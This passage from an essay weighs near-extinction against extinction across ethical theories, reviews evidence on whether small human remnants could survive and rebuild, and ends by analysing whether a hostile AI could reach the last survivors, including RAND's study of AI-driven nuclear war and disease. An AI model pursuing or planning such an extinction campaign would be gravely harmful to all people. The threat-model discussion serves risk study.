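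It need not count in full. As Beard and Kaczmarek point out, someone can accept Parfit's principle and still give priority to people who exist anyway. If w is the weight given to the benefit of coming into existence, compared with an equal benefit to an existing person, the sums become:

Loss from 99 per cent deaths = 0.99D + w(1 − q)F

Loss from 100 per cent deaths = D + wF

Parfit's ranking can hold even if the lost future gets little weight. If D is 1, F is 1,000 and w is 1 per cent, it holds when the chance of recovery is above about 0.55. At a recovery chance of 0.9, near-extinction is 18 per cent as bad as extinction. The weight matters much more if humanity's expected future is short. If that future is four centuries, as Thorstad estimates, and w is 10 per cent, the lost future is worth less than half as much as the lives of people now living. Parfit's ranking then fails even if the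 survivors are certain to recover.

### Contractualism

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism starts from what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of what it would do to them or to others like them, but not simply because the world would contain less value.

Finneron-Burns applies this to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. It would prevent billions of happy people from being born, and it would end the only known civilization and intelligent life. It could also cause existing people pain and early death, and could leave them in despair, with their projects made meaningless. She accepts only the last two reasons, which concern existing people, because those who are never born cannot complain and the loss of civilization, apart from its effects on people, is impersonal.

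Contractualism gives no ratio for Parfit's comparison. Each of the 8.2 billion people killed in the smaller war could reject a principle that allowed it, and in the larger war each of the 83 million additional victims could do the same. But contractualists do not normally add up complaints, so the additional ones do not produce a larger total. Both acts are gravely wrong, and a victim's complaint is no weaker because someone else survives. An AI company therefore could not answer the complaints of the people its mistake would kill by saying that a few others would probably survive.

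Her verdicts on sterilization are clearer than those of person-affecting views. Secretly sterilizing everyone would be wrong even if it caused no pain and nobody ever found out, because it would fail to respect the people sterilized. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered, the resulting extinction would probably wrong no one. An asteroid cannot act wrongly, but people who could have deflected it and didn't might have acted wrongly. The same reasoning suggests that if a machine is not a moral agent, any wrong in its killings lies with the people who built it.

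Finneron-Burns argues from contractualism that nobody has a duty to have a child merely because the child would have a good life. She also argues that it is wrong to knowingly create a child whose life will be very bad if avoiding this would be only a minor or moderate burden. A remnant could therefore agree to be the last generation, and might be obliged to if conditions were bad enough. She allows, however, that people might sometimes be obliged to have children for the sake of someone already alive, as when a new baby could provide bone marrow for a sick sibling. Ageing survivors who needed young people to grow their food might have a similar claim.

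Beard and Kaczmarek reply that contractualists need not ignore possible people. They argue that if someone would have been glad to be alive, we have a reason to object to a principle that prevents their life, even if that principle would not have made them worse off. Finneron-Burns worries that every principle would then be wrong, because some possible people go unborn whatever anyone does. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims could count for less than those of existing people, but they admit that their arguments would not compel a contractualist who disagreed. Leaving out possible people therefore seems optional for contractualists, though it spares them the difficulty of deciding how much an unborn person's claim is worth.

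### Views that value humanity itself

Other philosophers think extinction would be a great loss for reasons other than lost happiness. In the abstract of a paper published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton objects that the utilitarian account cannot explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since a dystopia could contain more total happiness.

Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. In his view, the right response is to help it last, as with a work of art or a natural wonder. It does not follow that there should be as many people as possible, so a few thousand survivors might preserve most of what Frick values without ever growing back into billions. Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that a person who treasures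 the Great Sphinx of Giza doesn't want more sphinxes. She adds that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, so there must be enough people to keep it going.

However, Frick wants humanity to flourish, not merely to survive, and he thinks continuity matters. He imagines a series of human generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge of those before it, and says that the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. A remnant that forgot its history within a century would come close to this case.

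A remnant of 5,000 people might farm a few valleys for a thousand years, live decently and then die out without having rebuilt anything. On the total view, this remnant saves almost nothing, because its members would live five million years between them, about as much as today's population lives in five hours. On Frick's view, it would preserve something irreplaceable for a thousand years, which is worth a good deal, though far less than what humanity might otherwise have had.

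Samuel Scheffler would probably also see much worth saving in a small surviving population. He argues that people who value something generally want it to last, and that much of what they value would vanish with humanity. His examples include singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. A surviving village could keep all of these, but not an opera house or most of the world's languages, so how much of the loss it would prevent depends on what people value.

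*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) contrasts this concern for preservation with a concern for progress. Developing an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Knutzen suggests that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut humanity off in the middle of important work. The main example is science, a project that generations share and that is far from finished. On this view, the farmers in the valleys save little, however happy they are, unless they keep the means for someone to resume the work. But a long interruption need not be a disaster. People lived by hunting and gathering for most of the species' roughly 300,000 years, so a thousand-year pause in science would be comparatively short.

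Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard have suggested that extinction would also be bad because it would defeat the purpose of sacrifices that people in the past made for later generations. A small remnant could honour those sacrifices if its members had lives worth living, even without telescopes or universities.

Finneron-Burns gives mere survival much less weight. In a case she calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. She thinks humanity is over even though people are still alive, because humanity consists of human beings with reason, culture and flourishing lives. Her case is persuasive partly because it is so extreme. She admits that she cannot say how many people it takes to make up humanity. A group of 5,000 who kept their culture and remembered the past would have a much better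 claim to be humanity than two people would.

Finneron-Burns also rejects the idea that machines could take humanity's place. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which seems to include AI. If science is all that matters, an AI that killed everyone and went on doing physics might complete humanity's work itself, and a human remnant would add little. Finneron-Burns replies that it can matter to people that human beings are the ones doing this work, even if it makes no difference to the universe. On her account, machines could not make up for the loss of the last survivors.

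Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises a difficulty for all these views by comparing extinction with a series of endless futures. If everyone's life is miserable and will never improve, extinction is better. If everyone's life is just worth living, survival is presumably better. Fanciullo then starts with a future in which every life is slightly bad and makes the lives slightly good, one at a time. For anyone who counts only welfare, survival becomes better once the good outweighs the bad. If humanity's existence has extra value, survival becomes better earlier, while the bad still outweighs the good. Supporters of these views must then either recommend continuing such a future for humanity's sake or say that the extra value appears only when lives are good enough, which Fanciullo considers arbitrary.

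The objection has some force, but it applies mainly to remnants whose lives are close to the borderline. The implication also seems less absurd if people choose such lives for themselves. A community might reasonably put up with slightly more bad than good to keep its language or faith alive. It would be harder to justify having children who would live such lives, because the children have no say.

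### Views that give extra weight to suffering

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to be miserable, but don't think anyone has a duty to have a happy one. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It has alarming implications when used to rank whole futures. Suppose a remnant's population stays at 83 million and one descendant in a thousand has a life worse than nothing. After a hundred generations, there would have been 8.3 million such lives. If the billions of good lives count for nothing, extinction would have been better. Beard and Kaczmarek raise a similar objection to views on which adding happy people is neutral. On those views misery would still count, so adding even a fortunate population could count as making things worse.

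A more moderate view counts both happiness and suffering but gives suffering more weight. If a remnant's future contains happiness H and suffering S, measured on the same scale, and suffering counts k times as much, that future is worth:

H − kS

Suppose a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness. If there are three units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the remnant's survival improves the outcome when k is below three and worsens it when k is above three. Negative utilitarianism, the strictest version of this view, counts only suffering, so the existence of the survivors' descendants makes the outcome worse if any of them suffer. The same would be true of present-day humanity, which for many people is reason enough to reject negative utilitarianism.

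People don't need an unusual theory to think that a hopelessly wretched remnant could be worse than extinction. The total view also implies this, and Fanciullo thinks those who value humanity for its own sake should accept it. The claim depends largely on the remnant having no hope, and real survivors might have a chance of something better. People can also easily misjudge which lives are wretched. Torbjörn Tännsjö, another philosopher, believes that many people in poor countries have lives that are not worth living. Finneron-Burns thinks most of them would disagree, while accepting that their lives are worse than other people's. A remnant would probably be poor, and people who had never met its members would be badly placed to decide that they were better off dead.

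Counting harm to animals can reverse Parfit's reasoning. Mogensen cites the philosopher Todd May, who thinks human cruelty to animals is so great, and so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. A remnant of 83 million would presumably do much less of this harm than 8.3 billion people do. But the harm would grow again if the population recovered, so on this view a higher chance of recovery would count against the remnant's survival.

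Even people who want humanity to end have reason to dislike the way a remnant might die out. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people. He allows that the last generation's lives might be so miserable that having a few more children could be justified, to let the population shrink gradually. He hopes to avoid the kind of ending in which a handful of old people die alone on separate continents. Although he thinks an empty world would be better, he rejects the view that anyone may kill the people in it.

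### The verdicts and moral uncertainty

| View | Near-extinction compared with extinction | When survivors make a large difference | 5,000 people who last 1,000 years but never rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Far less bad if recovery is likely, nearly as bad if not | If they regain a large, happy future | Save almost nothing |
| Simple person-affecting view | About 99% as bad | Never, beyond their own lives | Save only the original survivors' lives |
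| Wide person-affecting view | Somewhere between the two views above | If many descendants have good lives | Save very little |
| Contractualism | Both gravely wrong, with no ratio | Never, from the victims' standpoint | Do not lessen the wrong |
| Humanity's final value | Much less bad if survivors flourish | If they last, flourish and remember | Save a good deal |
| Unfinished projects | Nearly as bad unless the work resumes | If they restart science and culture | Save little |
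| Extra weight on suffering | Less bad or worse, depending on survivors' lives | If they suffer either very little or a great deal | Could be worse than extinction |

Few people are certain that any one view in this table is right. One response is to calculate an outcome's expected moral value by averaging its value across the views, weighted by one's confidence in each. Beard and Kaczmarek describe the argument that, because the future is so large, anyone who gives some credence to views that value it should give it heavy weight.

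Someone might give 10 per cent credence to the total view and 90 per cent to the simple person-affecting view. If both views use the same scale for the deaths of existing people, this has the same effect as giving the lost future a weight of 10 per cent. With F at 1,000, near-extinction is then 11 per cent as bad as extinction if the chance of recovery is 90 per cent, and 90 per cent as bad if the chance is 10 per cent. These figures are almost the same as under the total view alone. With F at 4, near-extinction is 74 per cent as bad even if the chance of recovery is 90 per cent, so the person-affecting view still has a lot of influence.

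The method favours whichever view involves the largest numbers, which is an uncomfortable way to settle a moral disagreement. Large numbers can also cancel out. If the same person moved 10 points of credence from the person-affecting view to one on which the future would be as bad as the total view makes it good, that view would offset the total view, and the ratio would return to 99 per cent. Contractualism fits the method poorly, since it supplies no quantity to multiply. Someone who acted only on the view they found most convincing, instead of using the method, could go from thinking near-extinction 99 per cent as bad as extinction to thinking it 10 per cent as bad after a slight change of mind.

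The expected-value argument is strongest for someone who expects a long future and thinks it more likely to be good than bad. They do not have to be a utilitarian to conclude that survivors could matter enormously. But they would still need to know whether a few thousand or a few million people could recover.

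## Whether a small population could last and rebuild

The survivors' chances are best if whatever killed everyone else has stopped, so this section first assumes that nobody is hunting or ruling them. Their chance of recovery, q, is then the product of three chances: that some of them survive the first years, that their descendants do not later die out, and that those descendants rebuild a technological society. If each chance is 80 per cent, q is about 51 per cent, just above the one half that Parfit's ranking requires.

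### The first years

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She is optimistic largely because survivors would inherit the supplies of those who died. Supplies that would support billions of people for no more than about a year would in theory support 800,000 for at least 50 years, although much of the food would spoil before then. Survivors would therefore have a "grace period", probably of several years or more, to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Petrol would remain usable for about five years and diesel for about ten, so survivors could drive to better land or to one another.

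Many survivors would already know how to grow their own food. Rodriguez puts the number of subsistence farmers at between one and two billion. If a disease killed at random, a group of 83 million survivors would include 10 to 20 million of them, and one of 5,000 would include 600 to 1,200.

Rodriguez also considers counterevidence from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who collected cases of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition had more than 100 fit, trained and well-supplied men, but they died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books, and she found almost all the knowledge that Henrich's explorers lacked in one popular survival handbook. That reply seems too quick, since someone who has read how to catch a seal may still be unable to catch one. The farmers are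 a better answer because they already have practical experience.

A nuclear war would make it harder for survivors to last and rebuild by cooling the climate for up to ten years. Rodriguez cites models in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, and she expects some farming to continue in places such as New Zealand. An engineered disease would not cool the climate or destroy buildings. Rodriguez thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even with only 800,000 survivors, ruined infrastructure and a colder climate. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

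The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, is gloomier about this stage. He argues that a modern society depends on electricity, water, transport and other systems at once, so the failure of one can bring down the rest. People also cooperate less when they doubt that they have a future together. In his main example, which he calls speculative, only one in 50 of the people who survive the disaster also survives the social collapse that follows. At that rate, 83 million survivors would fall to 1.7 million, and 5,000 would fall to 100.

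### Minimum viable population

A group that survives the first years may still be too small to last. Its minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals with a stated chance of lasting a stated time, so a stricter standard gives a larger number. The original definition, from 1981, required a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) used a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years and found a median of 1,377 individuals across 1,198 species. Traill et al. (2007) pooled published estimates for 212 species, adjusted them to a common standard and found a median of 4,169.

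Some conservationists concluded that any species needs about 5,000 adults to survive. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) found in *Minimum viable populations* that neither data nor theory supports such a general rule. Forecasters who count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction are therefore using a convention, and a population below that number could still recover.

Inbreeding is the best-known danger. Relatives often carry the same harmful genes, and a child who inherits a copy from each parent may fall ill. Scientific American's *An Evolutionary Biologist Imagines the Future Traits of Space Colonists* cites a study of Amish, Indian, Swedish and Utah populations in which infant mortality was roughly twice as high when the parents were first cousins.

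The speed of inbreeding depends on the effective population size, Nₑ. This is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the headcount, because children and old people do not breed and some adults have far more children than others. In each generation, the population loses this share of its remaining variety:

Share lost per generation = 1/(2Nₑ)

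If Nₑ stays at 50, then after about six generations the average child is as inbred as a child of first cousins. If it stays at 500, this takes about 64 generations. A population that grows quickly avoids most of the damage from inbreeding. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

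A small population can also die out through luck in births and deaths, even if it grows on average, as Tremblay (2026) explains in *Stochastic extinction*. Suppose that each adult leaves one surviving child on average, with ordinary variation. A generation of 1,000 will typically gain or lose about 30 people by luck, or 3 per cent, whereas a generation of ten will gain or lose about three, or 30 per cent. A few unlucky generations in a row could end the smaller group. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, argue that the usual replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman ignores this kind of luck. According to Ancient Origins, they put the required rate at 2.7.

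Finally, a small population may all live in one place. A flood or failed harvest that would be a regional tragedy today could then kill everyone. Rodriguez thinks this would make survivors confined to one small area, such as part of Australia, much more vulnerable to extinction.

### Estimates for humans

Published estimates of the smallest human population that could last range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands. Many come from plans for space travel, where designers want to know how many passengers to send.

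The lowest estimate of how many founders are needed is 98, from Marin and Beluffi's *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), which simulated a 6,300-year voyage to another star. The crew are unrelated and about 20 years old at the start, and the ship provides for them. Each year, whether couples may have children depends on the crew's size relative to the ship's capacity. Women give birth between 32 and 40, relatives may not have children together, and one disaster strikes nearly a third of the crew 2,500 years into the voyage. About half the voyages failed with 50 founders, and none failed with 98. Marin told Euronews (2018) that 98 people could also repopulate the Earth after a catastrophe. But a real group of survivors would include children, old people and relatives, and nobody would be managing its births. The simulation also leaves out genetic mutation and drift, and Marin and Beluffi call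 their figure a lower limit.

They also tested a case that tells us more about a small surviving population, in which women had an average of two children regardless of conditions on board. A crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. The larger crew had nearly a hundred times as many founders but lasted only about twice as long, because deaths kept exceeding births. Having more founders delays the extinction of a shrinking population but doesn't prevent it.

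Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, modelled a population closer to a real group of survivors, the hunter-gatherers who first settled the ancient landmass of Australia and New Guinea. They used birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers. In the model, a founding group of 1,300 to 1,550 people had about a 10 per cent risk of falling below 50 within 100 generations, or roughly 2,800 years. Death rates and fertility affected the result far more than the amount of food the land could provide. Clean water and competent midwives might therefore help a small group of survivors as much as several hundred extra people would.

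Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, gives by far the highest figures, 14,000 to 44,000 people, and recommends 40,000. Smith wants the travellers to stay in good health for five generations despite at least one severe catastrophe. But he also told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries, as many have. The two statements are compatible because his recommendation for a ship includes a wide safety margin that a surviving remnant would have to do without.

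| Source | Minimum | What the population must achieve | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | No failures in 100 simulated voyages of 6,300 years | Supplied ship, managed breeding |
| Rodriguez | 100–1,000 | Enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth | Balanced sexes, survivors in contact |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300–1,550 | 90% chance of staying above 50 people for 100 generations | Hunter-gatherer births and deaths |
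| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Good health for five generations | At least one severe catastrophe |

Hanson assumes that 100 people living close together would be enough, partly because groups of about 70 seem to have colonized Polynesia and the Americas. But Bradshaw and colleagues point out that such genetic estimates, including one of 70 people for the Americas, measure effective population size rather than headcount. The headcount they imply depends on the ratio between the two. If the effective size is a tenth of the headcount, a rough average across species, an effective size of 70 corresponds to 700 people. At the ratio in Smith's plan, where 40,000 people have an effective size of 23,400, it corresponds to about 120.

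### The disputed ancient bottleneck

Genetic evidence suggests that a small population can last a long time. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu and colleagues (2023) analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that humanity's ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. Their method, FitCoal, estimates past population sizes from how common each genetic variant is today.

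Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, think the bottleneck is probably a statistical artefact. They note that Hu and colleagues found it in African populations but not in others, which is odd because the two groups shared their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. When they simulated a population that had declined only mildly, two other methods recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal produced a sharp bottleneck. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a history without the bottleneck fits the genetic data better than one with it.

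The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found it more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their alternative history. They also simulated populations with a severe bottleneck, which FitCoal detected and mushi did not. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

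This answers part of the criticism by showing that FitCoal can find a real bottleneck. It doesn't resolve Deng and colleagues' most damaging result, that FitCoal also finds bottlenecks that never happened. The fossil evidence is ambiguous too. Zhou and colleagues cite a gap in the African record, but a scientist quoted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* would expect more gaps elsewhere if a severe climate shift had hit the whole world. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) propose a different history, in which two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and rejoined about 300,000 years ago. They do find a strong bottleneck in the larger population, but just after the separation, much earlier than Hu and colleagues' date.

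Even if Hu and colleagues are right, the bottleneck is limited evidence that a modern remnant could last and rebuild. Those ancestors had grown up living off the land, and 1,280 breeding individuals could mean about 2,000 to 13,000 people, depending on which of the ratios above applies. Only populations that survived have descendants whose genomes can be studied, so one success is weak evidence of how often such small populations fail. The ancestors also remained few for nearly 5,000 generations, and a remnant that did the same would have avoided extinction without recovering.

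### Why scattered survivors are weaker

Near-extinction would probably leave many small groups instead of one large one. Rodriguez counts this in humanity's favour, since a drought or epidemic that destroys one group will miss others. If each of n groups has the same chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

P(all die out) = pⁿ

She imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is only about one in 3,000. The same formula is less reassuring for smaller remnants. If survivors live in groups of 100, it gives the following chances of extinction:

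| Survivors | Groups | Each group 99% likely to die out | Each group 99.9% likely to die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 8,000 | Almost zero | 0.03% |
| 80,000 | 800 | 0.03% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 80 | 45% | 92% |

The difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent matters a great deal, but nobody can estimate the prospects of an isolated group of 100 people that precisely.

The groups' chances of survival are also probably not independent. A lingering disease or a long winter could reach every group, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If such a shared cause has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, extinction is at least 5 per cent likely however many groups there are.

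A single community of 8,000 people would be more exposed to a local disaster than those 80 isolated groups of 100, but stronger in most other ways. If half of the people breed, each small group loses genetic variety 80 times as fast as the large community. Chance variation in births and deaths changes the size of a small group by about 10 per cent in a generation, but that of the large community by only about 1 per cent. Small groups also find it harder to keep skills. If one person in 1,000 can set a broken leg properly, the large community has about eight people to do it and teach it, but roughly nine in ten of the small groups have nobody who can. If only one of the 80 groups lasts, the species has to rebuild from 100 people.

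Contact between small groups removes much of the disadvantage of being split up. In the simulations by Bradshaw and colleagues, ten parties of about 130 people, arriving 70 years apart, did about as well as 1,300 people arriving at once, because each new party reinforced those already there. The risk rose as the gaps between arrivals grew longer. Hanson thinks saving humanity might take many thousands of survivors, instead of 100, if they were spread across the Earth and could not come together.

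Whether scattered survivors could find one another depends on their numbers. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people survived in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area the size of Oxfordshire to find another. With 8,000 survivors, each band would have about 170,000 square kilometres to itself, more than England and Wales combined. Fires on hills, working radios and a habit of gathering at rivers and old cities would help. But after a plague, people might sensibly avoid strangers. Rodriguez lists this among her main uncertainties, although she doubts that thousands of groups would keep away from one another for a generation.

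### Regaining a technological society

The case for recovery after this point rests on how much survivors would inherit. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that civilization arose independently at least seven times, each time among people who had never seen one. Survivors would have domesticated crops and animals, the ruins of cities, and the knowledge that civilization is possible. Reforging iron from old railings is easier than smelting it from ore. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez on her project, makes a similar case in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He points to Hiroshima's recovery after the atomic bomb, and to crops that thousands of years of breeding have made far more productive than their wild ancestors.

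Past collapses suggest that people are good at starting again, but there were always other people elsewhere in the world. The rest of Japan helped to rebuild Hiroshima. Rodriguez observes that many societies collapsed and never recovered, while humanity carried on because its groups were varied and widespread. After a near-extinction, survivors might have no prosperous neighbour from whom to relearn what they had lost.

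Industry would be harder to rebuild than civilization. Farming and cities appeared several times, but the Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so nobody knows whether it was likely. Hanson thinks that a remnant of 100 people would have to retrace the path from hunting and gathering through farming to industry. Their machines would break down, and most of their books would describe things that so few people could not use. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) illustrates the underlying problem, a shortage of labor, by comparing the hours that a settlement's essential tasks require with the hours its members have. Larger groups do better because they can share tools and buildings. If nine in ten survivors had to grow food, a population of 5,000 would have 500 people for all other work, whereas a population of 83 million would have more than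 eight million.

Survivors would also have less coal and oil within easy reach than their ancestors had. *Population after a catastrophe*, a report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites depleted fuels and an altered climate among the reasons why a preindustrial society might never industrialize again, and concludes that such a society seems likely to go extinct eventually. Ord replies that abandoned mines and stockpiles would make coal easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century. Hanson, too, thinks that growth rates do not depend much on natural resources. MacAskill takes the problem more seriously and considers it a reason to leave coal in the ground. A commenter on the forum report objects that some places would probably keep their industry even if 90 per cent of people died, so nobody would need a second Industrial Revolution. That seems plausible if hundreds of millions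 of people survived, but much less so if only a few thousand did.

Climate change would be a slower problem. According to *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, six of 16 major climate tipping elements are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, including the long-term collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Survivors would have plenty of empty land to move to, but farming would suffer if the weather became less predictable.

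Hanson expects recovery within 20,000 years, provided that survivors can farm and share innovations. His historical figures show how much depends on this. The farming population doubled about every 1,000 years, whereas the earlier hunter-gatherer population took 250,000. Modern medicine might allow faster growth. Here is how long each remnant would need to return to 8.3 billion people if it grew steadily:

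| Remnant | Doubling every 1,000 years | Growing 0.37% a year | Growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 million | 6,600 years | 1,200 years | 460 years |
| 830,000 | 13,300 years | 2,500 years | 920 years |
| 5,000 | 20,700 years | 3,900 years | 1,400 years |

Bradshaw and colleagues derived the middle rate for hunter-gatherers with room to expand. People have rarely sustained that rate for long, because they run out of land or food.

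A slow recovery is dangerous only if the survivors remain fragile. Ord estimates natural extinction risk at one in 10,000 a century, which comes to about 2 per cent over 20,000 years, whereas a risk of 1 per cent a century would come to 87 per cent. Extinction would therefore be likely only if the survivors' risk stayed many times higher than the natural rate for most of that period. A few thousand people may face such a high risk at first, but it is harder to believe that their descendants would still face it after spreading over several continents.

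Those who did rebuild would eventually face nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI again. But q compares the survivors' future with the one lost, and humanity would have faced the same dangers without the catastrophe, so they lower q less than one might expect. Repeated collapses would lower q further if each one left people in a worse position, for example because they had burned more of the remaining coal.

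### Hanson's model of disaster severity

A remnant's chances depend so much on its size that it matters how often a disaster would leave one of each size. Hanson starts from the observation that many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law. The chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s is:

P(S > s) = ks^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and a low α means extreme events are relatively common. Hanson cites an α of 0.41 for deaths in wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for deaths from whooping cough and measles. When α is below 1, most expected deaths come from the rare disasters that kill a large share of humanity.

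Nobody has data on such disasters, so Hanson tries two ways of extending the law to a population of size T. With a "hard cutoff", the number killed, D, is S or T, whichever is smaller. Disasters then either leave a good many people alive or kill everyone, and near-extinction hardly ever happens. With a "soft cutoff", people differ greatly in their ability to survive, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are:

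1/D = 1/S + 1/T

The number of survivors, L, is T − D, which equals T²/(S + T). When few people survive, L is close to T²/S, so halving the number of survivors takes a disaster twice as severe. The chance of fewer than l survivors is then proportional to l^α.

In Hanson's example, which uses the figures for war, a hard cutoff gives roughly a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone, while a soft cutoff gives less than one in three million. With the soft cutoff, however, the chance that fewer than 100 people are left is one in 500,000, and Hanson assumes that so few would die out. If fewer than 83 million people survive, the soft cutoff implies about a 2 per cent chance that fewer than 5,000 do.

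Vermeer's hypothesis, that people are too numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all, in effect assumes a soft cutoff. If the cutoff is soft, survivors make extinction much less likely, and most surviving groups are fairly large. If it is hard, most disasters severe enough to threaten the last few thousand people would kill them too. Which assumption is right depends on the disaster. Individual luck and immunity matter a great deal in an epidemic but would matter little if the atmosphere became unbreathable.

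The exponent is also uncertain. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* estimates that disasters killing at least 1 per cent of people have happened about twice a century, and those killing at least 10 per cent about once in five centuries. Disasters ten times as severe were therefore ten times rarer, whereas Hanson's exponent for war would make them only 2.6 times rarer. If the historical pattern continued, extreme disasters would be much less common than Hanson's example implies. Neither pattern necessarily applies to an AI, which could keep causing damage until it achieved its aim.

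### The recovery chance by size of remnant

The evidence does not support a single figure for q. The ranges below are rough judgements based on two estimates. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, and Bradshaw and colleagues found a 10 per cent risk of extinction for a connected group of 1,300 or more. The ranges assume no hostile AI and no lasting damage that makes farming impossible. The last column multiplies the three before it.

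| Remnant | Lasts the first years | Avoids later decline | Regains a technological society | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 million | 95–99% | 95–99% | 60–95% | 54–93% |
| 830,000 | 80–97% | 80–98% | 40–90% | 26–86% |
| 83,000, scattered | 50–90% | 60–95% | 30–85% | 9–73% |
| 5,000, together on good land | 50–90% | 70–95% | 20–80% | 7–68% |
| 5,000, scattered | 10–50% | 30–80% | 20–80% | under 1–32% |

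Only the largest surviving group has a range for q that lies entirely above one half, the level required for Parfit's ranking to hold when the lost future is very large. Five thousand people living together on good land have about the same prospects as 83,000 scattered people. All the figures for q are somewhat too high, because a society could regain its technology and still have a worse future than the one humanity lost.

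The estimates for regaining technology are the weakest, because they rest on one example, the Industrial Revolution, but the other estimates are not much stronger. Rodriguez says she spent about an hour researching whether 800,000 survivors could withstand droughts, storms and disease. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time than anyone else studying whether humanity would recover.

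## Whether an AI could reach the last survivors

Survivors have these chances of recovery only if the AI that killed everyone else has stopped working or leaves them alone. If it keeps trying to kill them, killing the rest becomes harder over time, because those still alive are the people its earlier attacks were least effective against. Some live on small islands or in mountain valleys that few outsiders visit. Others are at sea, or went into isolation when they learned of the first deaths.

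Suppose that 1 per cent of people live in remote places, and that each attack kills 99 per cent of the people in connected places but only 10 per cent of those in remote ones. With these invented numbers, the first attack kills 98 per cent of humanity, the second kills 57 per cent of the survivors, and the third kills 11 per cent of those who remain. By then almost all the survivors live in remote places, so each later attack kills about 10 per cent of them. It takes 93 attacks to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and about 170 to kill the last person.

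An AI would presumably change its method well before the ninety-third attempt. But the new method would have to work on scattered groups with little in common except that the old one had missed them. The AI would also have to keep operating for months or years after society had collapsed. Power stations, factories and communications all need staff, so an attack that kills most people also disables much of the equipment for finding the rest.

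### RAND's three scenarios

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could overcome these obstacles. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute it, and they looked for one involving nuclear war, disease or the climate.

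The RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive and might re-establish the species. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, the researchers also thought that existing safeguards prevent AI from triggering such a war. That could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions.

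They were less sure about disease. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying they could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. The AI would still need another way to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

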